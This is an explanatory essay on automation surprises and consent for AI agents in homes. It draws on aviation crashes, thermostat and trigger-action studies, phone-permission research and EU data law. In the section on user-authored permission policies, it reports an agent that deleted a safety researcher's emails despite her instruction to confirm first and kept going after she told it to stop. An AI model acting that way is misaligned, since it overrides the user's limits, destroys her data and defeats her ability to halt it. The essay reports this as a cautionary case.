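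The first officer kept pushing the control wheel forward to descend, which moved the elevators (the hinged flaps on the tail) nose-down. The autopilots were steering for a climb, so they tilted the horizontal stabiliser (the larger surface that carries the elevators) nose-up. Within about 18 seconds, the stabiliser was close to its nose-up limit. The pilots did not realise this and continued the approach. When the engines' thrust rose, the aircraft pitched up steeply, stalled and crashed, 100 seconds after the first officer had touched the lever. Of the 271 people on board, 264 died.

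The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission found that nothing had directly warned the crew about the stabiliser, and that the pilots did not sufficiently understand the mode change or what would happen if they pushed against the autopilot. Airbus had designed a modification that would disconnect the autopilot if a pilot pushed hard enough in go-around mode, at least above 400 feet. But it had only recommended the change, and the airline had not yet made it.

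Both reports also criticise the crews, particularly their teamwork. But the Japanese investigators doubted that training alone could prevent such accidents, because people think less clearly under stress, so they recommended reviewing the design of the automation with this in mind. The same advice applies to a bedside agent, whose user may be half asleep.

### Living with a learning thermostat

All four causes can produce surprises in a home:

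| Cause | In the two crashes | With a thermostat that learns |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong picture of the system | Pilots did not know how the autopilot would respond to force on the wheel | A resident thinks the learning stops after the first week |
| One input, several meanings | "33" could be an angle or a speed | Turning the dial changes tonight's temperature and perhaps next week's schedule |
| Unintended mode change | The first officer triggered the go-around lever by accident | Someone sits still for two hours, and the thermostat switches to "away" |
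| Weak feedback | No alarm sounded as the stabiliser moved | The heating goes off without a sound |

For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 people in 19 American homes that had installed the first version of the Nest, a thermostat that built a schedule from the changes people made to the temperature. Ten of the households also kept a diary for three weeks.

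Most participants liked the Nest, mainly because it was much easier to control than their old thermostat, but they disagreed about how well it learned. Nine said it remembered their settings well enough, and many of them had regular routines. Eight said the learning did not work well. One of these eight had turned the temperature down for a visiting pregnant daughter, and the Nest had learned this as a new habit. The participant said, "I feel like I've lost control over it."

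The Nest also had a motion sensor. If it detected no movement for about two hours, the thermostat treated the home as empty and let the temperature drift to save energy. One participant was working at home when the room became uncomfortably warm, saw that it had reached about 80°F (27°C), and turned the feature off. For the next six hours, this person still walked past the thermostat once an hour so it would detect someone. A week later, the air conditioning ran all day in an empty house.

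Another participant had often pressed the thermostat to tell it that someone was still at home. When it later stopped switching to "away", this person suspected that the pressing had taught it not to. Months later, they concluded that the thermostat was in a bad place for detecting movement. A third participant deleted some unwanted entries from the schedule. The thermostat then seemed to stop learning, which the participant said was "probably my fault".

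In four of the ten diary households, the air conditioning or heating sometimes ran in an empty home because the Nest had not detected that everyone was out. The sample probably understates how confusing such a device can be, because most participants were interested in technology. In 18 of the 19 homes, the main user was a man who had usually chosen and installed the Nest himself, so he had more reason to study it than other residents did.

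### Misreading "if this, then that"

Many smart homes use trigger-action rules that people write, such as "If it starts raining, close the window." People often misunderstand these rules, even though they might seem easier to predict than a schedule that a machine learns.

People can confuse an event, which happens at a moment, with a state, which lasts. "If the brightness falls below level 3, turn on the light" describes an event, so if the room is already dark when someone creates the rule, the light stays off until the brightness rises and falls again. *Supporting mental model accuracy in trigger-action programming* (Huang and Cakmak, 2015) reports two user studies in which people interpreted such rules inconsistently and made mistakes when writing them.

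They also distinguish three types of action. Some finish immediately, such as sending a message. Others take a while and then end, such as brewing coffee, and some continue until something stops them, such as keeping a light on. A person who writes "If I come home, turn on the hall light" may expect the light to go off when they leave, although the rule doesn't include an instruction to turn it off.

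*How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019) sorted possible faults in trigger-action rules into ten classes, involving timing, the order in which rules run, and users' mistaken expectations. The researchers showed 153 people a series of rules, half of them faulty, and asked what each rule would do. For most of the ten classes, people predicted less accurately when the fault was present. Someone who can't predict what a faulty rule will do is unlikely to find the fault before it surprises them.

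In *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) asked 30 people to repair faulty rules in a simulated three-dimensional home. Each person had five tasks. In one, the bedroom blind opened while it was dark outside. A third of the participants edited the rules without help, and the others used one of two tools that suggested repairs. With one tool, people marked on a timeline when a device should or should not have acted. The other tool looked for occasions when they had reversed an automatic action by hand.

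People in all three groups confused the parts of a rule, for example by treating "while", which sets a condition, as a second trigger:

| Group (50 sessions each) | Sessions with this confusion | Fully correct repair in those sessions | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 21 | 0 | 4 min 54 s |
| Timeline | 23 | 14 | 10 min 57 s |
| Manual reversals | 20 | 12 | 5 min 57 s |

People using the tools were still confused, but they could choose a good repair without fully understanding the rules. The tools also created a new problem because people misread the rules they suggested, for instance taking "above" for "below". This happened 28 times with the timeline tool and 18 times with the other, compared with one session in the group that wrote its own repairs. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people misread a rule more easily if they did not write it.

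That is a warning for homes where a language model writes the rules. A person can say "Keep the hall light on when it's dark" without knowing the difference between an event and a state, but the agent still has to choose one, and the person may never see which. Language models can also leave temporary changes in place, as the Nest did. The Nest added them to its schedule, while the models that Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested often failed to restore the old setting.

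### Previews and small steps

An agent can prevent some surprises by showing what it is going to do. *Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules* (Corno, De Russis and Monge Roffarello, 2019) presents a tool that points out possible conflicts between home rules and lets people simulate the rules step by step. In an exploratory study with 15 people, the tool helped participants find and understand problems that are hard to discover on existing platforms.

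People may not look at a preview, though. The tools built by Zhang and colleagues could show how a suggested repair would have changed the past few days in the home. People looked at this preview in only 9 of 100 sessions, even though the researchers had introduced it in a tutorial. People can also look at a plan and still miss its faults, as the Boeing pilots did. A short line in a place where people already look, such as "Heater off at 2:00" on the bedside clock, will probably prevent more surprises than a detailed chart in an app.

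Another remedy is for the agent to start with a small change. Suppose a bedroom loses 1°C an hour without heating. If the agent turns the heater off at 2 a.m. and nobody notices until 5 a.m., the room is 3°C colder. If the agent lowers the target temperature by 1°C instead, the room gets at most 1°C colder, however long everyone sleeps.

People are less likely to notice small steps, however. If the agent lowers the target by 1°C every week and nobody objects, the bedroom could be 4°C colder after a month, though nobody chose that temperature. The agent should therefore stay within one step of the last temperature a person chose until somebody confirms the change. Neither Yang and Newman nor Zhang and colleagues tested this remedy, so the case for it here rests on reasoning.

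### Traces, explanations and too many notices

If an agent surprises people, they need to find out what it did. The Nest's app had an energy history that showed when the heating or cooling had run. One participant noticed that the air conditioner was running for ten hours a day or more, raised the temperature by one degree, and saw the running time fall to six or seven hours. However, most participants looked at the history less often once they had settled into a schedule, so a record is more useful for investigating a problem than for discovering one.

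The timeline tool gives more direct evidence that a record helps. People who used it were less likely to mistake which device had gone wrong or when, and they were significantly more successful than the unaided group in three of the five tasks. They also took more than twice as long, which may be acceptable for a gate that repeatedly stays open at night but not for a lamp.

People may have a record of what happened and still not know why. Seven weeks before the Strasbourg crash, the captain of the plane that crashed had reported that another A320 suddenly started descending at 5,000 feet a minute while levelling off. The captain overrode the autopilot. The airline and the manufacturer investigated but could not explain the descent, so the captain could learn little from it.

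At home, people rarely want to study how a system works. Yang and Newman found that people became curious only when something went wrong. They suggest giving small explanations during ordinary use, which they call incidental intelligibility. For example, when someone turns up a cold radiator, the display could show "Off since 2:00: no movement detected". The person can read this in a second and learn both what happened and how the sensor works.

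An agent built on a language model can also answer a spoken question such as "Why is it so cold in here?" It should base its answer on a log of what triggered the action. If it has only the current temperature and the question, it may give a plausible but false reason, and the person will try to fix the wrong thing.

The usual objection to frequent notices is that people stop paying attention to them. In 1976 and 1977, crews at Air Inter, the airline involved at Strasbourg, tried out a ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft is in danger of flying into the ground. It gave so many false alarms that the airline chose not to install it, and French rules did not require it. The A320 therefore flew towards the mountain without a warning that the Commission of Investigation describes as the crew's last opportunity to notice the problem.

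American regulators had required the system despite similar problems, and they were right not to do without it because of false alarms. According to the FAA, the United States averaged 2.8 crashes of this kind a year in the five years before 1975. After airlines fitted the system, most years had none. Other improvements may have contributed, but between 1983 and 1991, at least 35 crews reported that a warning had prevented an accident. The false alarms did need fixing, so manufacturers developed versions with better alarms, and American air traffic control changed its procedures to avoid setting off false ones.

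A home agent can keep its notices rare by deciding whether each action needs one. Suppose it takes 60 actions a day, two of which could do lasting harm. If it sends a notice for every action and people read one in ten, they will probably miss both of the important ones. If it sends only those two, people might read nine in ten. Dimming a lamp in an occupied room needs no notice, because everyone there can see the light change.

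### Stopping and undoing

At Nagoya, pushing on the controls did not stop the autopilot. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission recommended that pilots be able to take control at any altitude and in any phase of flight by pushing hard enough. This suits an emergency because people push on the controls anyway. At home, pressing a device's own button should likewise override the agent in any mode. The agent should then leave the device alone for a while. One Nest user who wanted 75°F for the evening complained, "Don't turn it back to something else."

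A stop control also has to show that it has worked. The person who kept walking past the thermostat had already turned off the motion feature but wasn't sure this had solved the problem. A single "Stop" button that visibly ends everything the agent is doing would be easier to trust than a separate setting for each feature.

Stopping an agent doesn't reverse what it has done. The autopilots at Nagoya were on for only about 30 seconds, but the stabiliser stayed close to its nose-up limit for roughly another 20. Similarly, when a person tells a home agent at five in the morning to stop, the heater it turned off stays off. The person also needs an undo command that restores every device the agent changed to its previous state, including the exact temperature. The agent should leave alone any device that someone has adjusted since, because one person's "undo" could otherwise cancel another person's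 decision.

Even with an undo command, an action is reversible in practice only if someone notices it in time, knows how to reverse it, and the effects do not outlast the reversal. Let n be the chance that someone notices in time, k the chance that they then know how to reverse the action, and e the share of the harm that remains even after they do. The share of the harm that the household can expect to suffer is

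1 − n × k × (1 − e)

These invented figures apply it to three unwanted actions, the last two while everyone is asleep:

| Unwanted action | Notices in time (n) | Knows how (k) | Harm that outlasts reversal (e) | Share of harm suffered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimming a lamp | 99% | 98% | 2% | 5% |
| Turning the heater off | 30% | 90% | 20% | 78% |
| Unlocking the front door | 5% | 98% | 0% | 95% |

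Only the change to the lamp is reversible in practice, though a designer might classify all of these actions as reversible because the software can reverse each with one command. Turning the heater back on at five restores the setting at once, but the room may take an hour to warm up, and nobody gets back the lost sleep. Locking the door removes the danger if nobody has come in yet, but it can't undo a burglary.

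A designer can use the weakest condition to decide what to improve. A better undo button would hardly help with the door, because k is already 98%. A chime that raised n from 5% to 90% would reduce the share of harm suffered from 95% to 12%. It would also wake people, which is worthwhile for a door that should be locked but not for a lamp. For the heater, a less disruptive solution is to turn it back on automatically if the room falls below a set temperature, so that nobody has to notice the problem.

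Acting first and relying on correction is therefore a poor strategy for a door at night, however well it works for a lamp.

### What a correction teaches

Each correction is ambiguous evidence of what people want. Someone who turns the heater back on may want it on at all times or only at that hour, or they may just have a chill or a guest staying. The Nest could not tell these cases apart because it learned mainly from people's changes to the temperature setting, and it gave them no convenient way to say which changes to forget.

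Yang and Newman propose exception flagging, in which the agent learns from ordinary behaviour but lets people mark changes it should ignore. The person with the pregnant daughter could have pressed "just for now". This requires effort only in unusual cases. But Yang and Newman acknowledge that people don't always know at the time whether a change is an exception; a visit planned for two days, for example, can last a month.

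An agent could instead treat every correction as temporary until the corrections form a pattern. If someone turns the heater back on three nights in a row, the clock could show "Leave it on every night?" the next evening. This would be slower than the Nest, which took about a week to build its first schedule, but one unusual evening would not change the household's routine. Some Nest users changed their own behaviour to suit the thermostat. One found the learned schedule so erratic that they erased it and then changed the temperature no more than three times a day, so that the thermostat had less to learn.

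Actions that nobody corrects are harder to learn from. The tool that looked for manual reversals counted an automatic action as a mistake if a person undid it within a minute. This helped when a light came on in a bright room, because people noticed and switched it off. In two other tasks, a garage door or an entrance gate stayed open while people were away or asleep, so nobody closed it. In those tasks, people using this tool did not do significantly better than people with no help, but people who marked the mistakes afterwards on the timeline did.

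The researchers had also encouraged participants to reverse unwanted actions. At home, people may put up with small annoyances or not know they can correct them, so a tool like this would have even less to learn from.

An agent that counts every uncorrected action as a success will therefore learn most of its false lessons from the actions people are least likely to notice. It can allow for this by estimating how often people would have corrected a mistake:

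share of actions that are unwanted ≈ corrections ÷ (actions × chance that someone corrects an unwanted one)

Suppose the agent dims a lamp 100 times and turns off a heater 100 times, and people didn't want 40 of each. They correct 90% of the mistakes with the lamp but only 10% of those with the heater, so the agent receives 36 corrections for the lamp and 4 for the heater. If it ignores this difference in correction rates, it will estimate that only 4% of its heater actions were unwanted. The formula gives the correct figure of 40% for both.

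The heater estimate still depends heavily on a few corrections. It would fall to 20% with two corrections instead of four, and rise to 60% with six. Two more or fewer corrections would change the lamp estimate by only about two percentage points. The agent also needs the 10% figure, which it can't learn from silence, so it would still have to ask about a few randomly chosen nights.

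## Permission given in advance

Asking about a few randomly chosen nights still means asking at night. The two people in the bedroom might prefer to decide once, over breakfast, for the whole winter. They would then be giving a standing permission, which is consent given in advance for a class of later actions. People can give it when answering is easy, but they have to do so without knowing what any particular night will be like.

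### Writing one for the heater

"You can turn the heater off at night" leaves a lot open. The agent doesn't know whether ten o'clock counts as night, how cold the room may get, or whether a guest can give the order. A permission that has to guide an agent months later should settle at least six things:

| What it settles | Wording for the bedroom heater | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
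| Action | Turn the heater off and back on | The agent also turns off the purifier |
| Limits | Keep the room at 17°C or above | The room is freezing by five |
| Circumstances | Between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m., once the room has been quiet for 20 minutes or when a resident asks | The heater goes off while someone is reading |
| Duration | Until March 31 | The rule is still running after the residents have forgotten it |
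| Who may use it | The two residents | A guest changes the heating for everyone |
| Withdrawal | Either resident presses the heater's button or says "leave the heater alone" | One resident can't stop what the other set up |

Suppose the residents' dog has puppies in the bedroom in February. Newborn puppies can't keep themselves warm, so a resident sets the heater to 26°C and goes to bed. By 11:20 the room has been quiet for 20 minutes, so the agent turns the heater off. This keeps to all six terms, but it puts the puppies in danger as the room cools towards 17°C.

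The residents could limit the permission to times when the heater is set between 18 and 22°C, the range they used before they gave permission. Outside that range, the agent would leave the heater alone and ask the next evening. The rule doesn't need to mention puppies, because most unusual reasons for wanting heat lead people to set the heater outside that range. This works better than pausing the permission whenever someone has adjusted the heater that evening, which would protect the puppies on the first night but not on the second, when the heater is already at 26°C and nobody needs to touch it.

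Permission given in advance can also fail with little harm. If someone hangs a wet shirt near the heater and leaves the heater at 21°C, an agent with permission to turn it off will do so, and the shirt will still be damp in the morning.

An agent also can't tell from a standing permission what someone wants. The heater permission lets the agent act on "Turn it off", but "it" could still mean the lamp. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions for AI agents, recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for, and that the boundaries stay in place when the agent changes its plan.

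### Second thoughts about phone permissions

Phone apps have relied on standing permissions for years. When someone installed an app, early versions of Android, Google's phone software, listed everything the app would be able to access. People could accept the whole list or do without the app.

Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, tested whether people who had given apps access still agreed to it when the apps used it. They gave 36 people modified phones for a week. The phones logged 27 million requests for protected resources, three-quarters of them when the person had no sign that the app was running.

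Afterwards, the researchers showed participants screenshots of what they had been doing when an app requested something sensitive, such as their location or text messages. Participants would have blocked 35% of 423 requests, and 30 of the 36 people would have blocked at least one. They objected to 29% of requests from apps visible on the screen and 43% of those from apps running out of sight. The most common reason was that the app didn't seem to need the data. One participant, for example, didn't know why an alarm clock needed their location.

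Participants also had little idea what they had agreed to. The researchers asked them to pick, from five options, what the app had been accessing. For the requests they wanted to block, they chose correctly 24% of the time, when guessing would have given 20%.

In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues studied 131 people for about a month each. Once a day, participants answered a prompt on their phone about whether they would have allowed a request an app had just made. They said they would have denied 60% of the 4,224 requests, all of which the phone had already allowed.

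That figure probably overstates how much access people would refuse in practice. The prompt made clear that saying no had no effect, so people could refuse without giving up a weather forecast or a map. More than half the prompts were about lists of nearby Wi-Fi networks. These lists can reveal where a phone is, but people may have refused just because the request looked odd.

Newer versions of Android ask the first time an app wants a certain type of data and then repeat that answer. To see how well this works, the researchers compared people's first answers with their later ones. Just over half the participants allowed or denied nearly everything. The other 47% varied their answers, partly according to whether the app was visible. The table gives the share of choices that each rule matched for the middle person in each group:

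| Rule | Everyone | People with nearly constant answers | People with varying answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything accepted at installation | 25% | 6% | 44% |
| Repeat the first answer for that app and type of data | 85% | 93% | 64% |
| Predict from other people's answers and 12 of the person's own | 97% | Nearly 100% | About 80% |

Asking once therefore worked well for people who would have given the same answer each time, but it was wrong about a third of the time for people who considered the circumstances. For example, someone might let an app see their location while looking for a bus stop, and the app can then use the same permission at midnight.

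### Predicting what someone would answer

The bottom row of the table comes from a statistical model that Wijesekera and colleagues trained to predict each person's answers. The model used the type of data, the time of day, whether the app was visible, which app was on the screen, and how the person had answered similar questions. If the model's confidence in a prediction was low, the phone could prompt the person for an answer.

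The headline result of 97% is for the median of all 131 participants, most of whom were easy to predict. For people whose answers varied, the researchers report that 12 questions reduced errors by 43% compared with repeating the first answer, which still leaves about one prediction in five wrong. All ten people for whom the model made low-confidence predictions were in this group.

More recent work applies the idea to AI agents, which may need many kinds of data that nobody listed beforehand. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant. In 20 scenarios, participants said whether the assistant could share certain data always, just this once, not this time or never. The researchers then combined a language model that learned from each person's earlier answers with a method that drew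 on similar people's answers.

The combined system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, or 94.4% when it kept only its most confident predictions. With no history from the person, it was right 66.9% of the time, and answers from one to four earlier requests added about 11 percentage points. These are good results for so little data, but a household agent that made 40 predictions a day would still get about two wrong, even at 94.4% accuracy.

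People were most consistent about entertainment and the smart home, where about 85% either allowed everything or refused everything. For shopping, finance and travel, 32% to 44% did. A single yes or no given in advance may therefore work better for lights than for purchases. The smart-home results seem to provide little evidence about cameras or door locks, because the only smart-home tool in the detailed breakdown controls lighting.

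A system that learns from people's choices also learns their mistakes. Wu and colleagues' study included some data that the assistant didn't need. An example might be a passport number for a domestic flight. When participants wrongly believed that such data was necessary, they shared it 78% of the time. A model that predicted these choices perfectly could still share data that the person would have kept private if they had understood the task.

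An agent can use predictions to decide which questions to ask first or which setting to suggest, but not as a substitute for consent. A person could also permit the agent to act on its predictions, but this would be another standing permission and would need the same six terms. For example, a resident might let the agent act on predictions about lamps until the end of the month, but not on any about the front door.

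### Letting people write the rules

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested permissions that people set themselves. The 113 participants had no professional background in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

One group approved or refused every action. An AI model reviewed the actions for a second group. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" beforehand for each of four types of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

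The group with rules did worst, blocking about 40% of the seven unwanted actions. That was 20 percentage points less than people who judged every action and 14.5 points less than the AI reviewer. The group with rules saw fewer prompts, an average of 10.9 instead of 18, but did not reliably save time when setting the rules was included.

Much of this follows from the rules participants set. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically under a standing "allow" rule. Perhaps people who had set up rules felt protected and checked the prompts less carefully, but the experiment can't show this because the three designs differed in too many ways.

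The result is stronger evidence against broad rules than against narrow ones. A single rule for "spend money" has to cover both a carton of milk and a new laptop, so "ask" is a sensible choice. Participants in Yan's experiment had no option to set a narrower rule, such as one allowing purchases of up to €20 from one shop until Friday, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have committed to one.

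A rule also has to control what the agent does. Yan describes an agent that deleted messages from a safety researcher's inbox after she had told it to "confirm before acting". It kept going when she told it to stop. Her instruction was only text for the language model to interpret. A separate program between the agent and its tools can block a forbidden action whatever the model outputs, if the program recognises the action. Yan built such a program, which uses a language model to label each tool by its effects. On 100 deliberately difficult tools, its main label agreed with human reviewers 90% of the time. When it isn't confident about a label, it asks the user.

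Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found that none fully combined low user effort, precisely defined rules and predictable enforcement. The five commercial agents they tried in May and June 2026 mostly offered either frequent prompts or automatic review that users could barely see or control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to give that approval in advance.

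### What current products hold back

On September 16, 2026, Google opened early access to a connection that lets outside AI agents, including Anthropic's Claude, control a Google Home. Only subscribers to Google's $20-a-month plan in the United States can use it. *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a connected agent can reach every device and its event history, but that Google blocks it from unlocking doors. Google's documentation warns of "unexpected or even undesired behaviour".

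The block on unlocking doors covers the most obvious danger, but an agent that can read the history of every light and camera can still work out when the house is usually empty. A person who connects an agent grants all of this access in a single step. Google offers finer control over ordinary apps. According to Google's *Data security and privacy on linked third-party app*, whoever manages the home can grant or revoke an app's access by type of device. An app must also pass a certification before it can request access to locks.

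Anthropic's limits on Claude vary by product. Claude Duet, which it introduced in October 2026, watches a person's inbox, calendar and other apps. Schock (2026), in *Agenten-Alarm 🤖 Claude Duet handelt, bevor Sie überhaupt fragen*, reports that Duet can read and write drafts by itself but needs approval to send, pay, sign or delete anything. It can't trade securities or transfer money between accounts, even with approval.

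In Claude for Chrome, which works in a web browser, the user can approve a plan, giving Claude standing permission to act within it for one task. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude still checks before downloading a file or entering sensitive information, and asks again if it needs to depart from the plan. It can't make purchases or permanently delete files at all. But in Gmail, users can let Claude send replies without approving each one. TechRadar reported that this worried many users.

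Wearables and cars have narrower permissions. Turning on Gemini in Google's glasses doesn't give it standing permission to use the camera, and under the UN rules a driver's decision to use assisted driving lasts only until the trip ends.

An outright ban still works when someone taps "yes" without reading. This matters because people in Yan's experiment approved most of the unwanted actions that went ahead. But a ban also stops people who have a good reason to allow the action. Someone who has fallen and can't reach the front door might badly want an agent to open it for a neighbour.

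### Consent under European data law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since 2018, sets conditions for consent to the use of personal data. Applied to the bedside agent, they mean roughly this:

| Condition | What it requires of the bedside agent's maker |
|---|---|
| Freely given | The lamp still works if the user won't let the company train its software on their voice |
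| Specific | Training and advertising need separate answers |
| Informed | The user knows who will use the recordings and for what |
| Unambiguous | The user does or says something that clearly means yes |
| Withdrawable | Saying no later is as easy as saying yes was |

Silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes do not count as consent. A company must also be able to show that the person agreed. A log entry for a nod would be poor proof if the sensor often mistakes other movements for nods.

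Consent is only one of several legal grounds for using personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, explained in its 2021 guidelines on voice assistants that a company doesn't need separate consent for processing that is strictly necessary to carry out a user's spoken command. Using the recordings to improve the software or build an advertising profile is a different purpose. Recognising people by their voices involves biometric data, which generally requires explicit consent. A bedside agent that told the two residents' voices apart to learn their habits separately would probably need explicit consent from both.

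In its guidelines on connected cars, also from 2021, the Board warns that the usual ways of obtaining consent can produce "low-quality" consent in a vehicle. A carmaker can't bundle consent into the contract for buying or leasing the car. The Board also recommends that a car use location data only when the driver starts a function that needs it, not continuously from the moment the engine starts, and show when location tracking is active.

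In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR that, as published, would require an easy way to refuse access to data on a device. After a refusal, the company would have to wait at least six months before asking again for the same purpose. This would help reduce needless questions and protect privacy, since a speaker couldn't repeat a request every evening until its owner gave in.

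All of this law governs personal data, not who may move a car, spend money or open a door. A driver who lets Gemini read their calendar has not authorised it to change lanes or pay for parking. Vehicle regulations and traffic law govern lane changes. Under EU payment rules, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it, and the bank usually has to verify the payer's identity in two independent ways. An agent may therefore need several permissions for one errand, and withdrawing consent to calendar use wouldn't cancel a parking space the agent had already booked.

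### Agreeing to what nobody foresaw

The main objection to standing permission is that people can't agree to something they can't foresee. The residents never considered puppies when they gave the agent control of the heater, so it seems wrong to say they agreed to a cold room for the puppies. The phone studies support this objection, since people rejected many uses of access they had already granted. AI agents make the problem harder because, as Wu and colleagues point out, an agent often works out what it needs only while doing the task, so even its maker couldn't give the user a complete list of those needs at installation.

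People often agree to things they can't fully foresee. Someone who gives a neighbour a key to water the plants hasn't imagined a burst pipe, but would want the neighbour to go in and turn off the water. This works because the neighbour can tell what the permission was for. Agents are less dependable at this, as their failures with unstated limits show, so a permission for an agent has to state more of its limits.

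Good limits also reduce how much a person needs to foresee. If the residents know that the room will stay at 17°C or above and that the permission ends in March, they can judge whether they would accept the worst likely result without imagining every reason for a cold night. Even this judgement can be wrong, as it was with the puppies, because the residents chose 17°C with healthy adults in mind. The permission should therefore also lapse when conditions are unusual.

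An expiry date limits the harm when a household changes. If the change comes at a random moment, a one-year permission will be out of date for an average of six months before anyone reviews it, compared with 45 days for a 90-day permission. The benefit disappears if people renew without reading, so the agent should show what it did under the permission, such as "Heater off on 61 nights, turned back on by hand on 9", before it asks for another 90 days.

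Some invented figures show when a narrow permission is worth having. They cover 300 nights on which the agent could turn off the heater, and assume that people answer every question correctly:

| Arrangement | Questions | Unwanted actions |
|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | 300 | 0 |
| Narrow permission, renewed four times | 34 | 3 |
| Broad permission without an end date | 0 | 15 |

The narrow permission leads to 34 more questions than the broad one and prevents 12 unwanted actions, so it is the better choice if an unwanted action is at least three times as bad as a question. Compared with asking every time, it spares the residents 266 questions but allows three unwanted actions, so it is worthwhile unless an unwanted action is more than about 89 times as bad as a question.

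A chilly bedroom probably falls between those limits, even if the questions come at night. An unlocked front door doesn't, because one burglary is worse than answering 89 questions. It also has no equivalent of the 17°C minimum, since no lock setting can limit what a stranger does once inside. People would do better to put up with the questions about the door. The case for a narrow permission for the heater is good but still rests mainly on reasoning, because participants in Yan's experiment could choose only broad rules, without limits on amounts or an expiry date.

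## Consent from other people in the home or nearby

Two residents can agree over breakfast how an agent may use their heater. A grandparent who sleeps in that bedroom at Christmas had no part in the agreement. A babysitter doesn't choose where the speaker's camera points, and someone on a train doesn't choose to sit opposite a person in camera glasses. These people differ in what they know about the device and in how they could accept or refuse it:

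| Person | What they probably know | How they could agree | How they could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account holder | Every device, its settings and its history | In the app | Change the settings |
| Other resident | The devices they use, but perhaps not the rules behind them | When the household sets up the agent | Press the device's button or ask the account holder |
| Child | That the speaker answers | Through a parent, with more say as they get older | Complain to a parent |
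| Guest | What the host mentions | When they arrive | Ask the host to unplug it, which may feel rude |
| Nanny or carer | What the employer mentions | Before taking the job | Turn down the work |
| Car passenger | What they see and hear in the car | When they get in | Ask the driver |
| Stranger near a wearable | Often nothing | Rarely at all | Walk away or confront the wearer |

A nanny who objects to a camera may have to give up the job. *Security and Privacy Perspectives of People Living in Shared Home Environments* (2024) cites research in which the balance of power between nannies and their employers limited the nannies' privacy choices. A nanny's "that's fine" is therefore weaker evidence of agreement than a housemate's.

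A passenger shares the risk of a lane change but has no wheel or brake to stop it. They can object to smaller things, such as the assistant reading the driver's messages aloud. When stopping does little harm, an agent can let more people stop an action than start it, so the car should obey "stop reading" from any seat, even if it accepts "read my messages" only from the driver.

### How the installer gains control

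Whoever installs a smart device usually creates the account, connects it to their own phone and writes the first rules. *Who's In Control* (Geeng and Roesner, 2019), a study with 18 participants, found that the people who led the setup had more access to the devices' functions, knew more about what the devices and the other residents were doing, and could restrict what others used. Existing differences in power, such as those between parents and children, carried over into the smart home.

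Later studies report similar patterns. Koshy, Park and colleagues (2021), in *We Just Use What They Give Us*, report that the people who configure a smart home often end up with more control over it than the rest of the household. *Resisting or Embracing the Smart Home*, based on interviews with 26 people in 15 Danish households, found that mainly men installed and maintained the technology, as in the homes with the Nest thermostat. In *Control in Context* (2026), Zaidi, Karanika and colleagues quote a participant whose wife can't change the routines the participant adds in one manufacturer's app.

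These problems can arise even when the person who installed the system isn't domineering. If only one of two residents knows that a routine turns off the hall light at eleven, the other may think the light is broken. They can't object to a rule they have never heard of, so the agent has no reason to treat their silence as agreement.

### What households did with access rules

Zeng and Roesner (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, built an app that gave households more ways to share control. Seven households near Seattle, with 19 active participants, used it for about a month. They included couples, roommates and families. The app offered four kinds of limit:

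- **Roles:** only administrators could change the settings, and each device could have a list of permitted users.
- **Location:** a person could control a device only when they were near it or at home.
- **Supervision:** a restricted person could use a device while an authorised person was nearby.
- **Asking:** someone without permission could send a request to someone who had it.

Participants had plausible uses for these limits. One mother wanted the nanny to control the lights during the working day but not from the nanny's own home. She also gave her husband the same role as a child because he had caused confusion by connecting some devices several times. Another mother didn't want her children to change the rule that turned on the porch light at night.

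Most households tried the limits for a few days and then chose the least restrictive setting. Only one, a flat shared by three roommates, kept any restriction on who could use a device. Each roommate controlled the light in her own bedroom, and none tried to switch on another's.

People most often dropped the limits out of trust, though convenience mattered too. One participant said that household members needed to turn off a forgotten light remotely more often than they needed to stop each other from doing so. Voice control also made the limits easy to get around. One participant used an Amazon Echo to let her mother-in-law control the home without the app.

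Trust may have worked so well because Zeng and Roesner recruited people who were interested in smart homes and probably got on well with each other. The participants also chose their own devices, and a hall lamp is unlikely to cause serious conflict. They did want limits for guests and children on more sensitive devices such as cameras. The study therefore suggests that an agent can rely on people's courtesy to each other for most decisions about lamps, but it is weak evidence about locks and microphones.

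The restriction that lasted followed a boundary the roommates already respected, the bedroom door. An agent could base its initial settings on such boundaries instead of leaving them blank. It would also need to distinguish between a device's functions. *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)* (He, Golla and colleagues, 2018) found that people's preferences depend on both the function and their relationship with the person using it. For example, many people might let a guest unlock the door but not delete the record of who came in. *KRATOS* (2019), which presents a system for homes whose residents make conflicting demands, notes that most platforms at the time gave a person either full control or none, although some smart locks offered guests temporary access.

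### Devices that control or frighten a partner

In an abusive relationship, the installer can use their advantages to harm the other person. Zeng and Roesner deliberately left such relationships out of their study, but they cite cases in which abusers harassed people by remote control and disguised it as automatic behaviour. *Security and Privacy Perspectives of People Living in Shared Home Environments* summarises research by McKay and Miller on abusers who exert power over someone by using smart devices to control the temperature, hot water and lighting.

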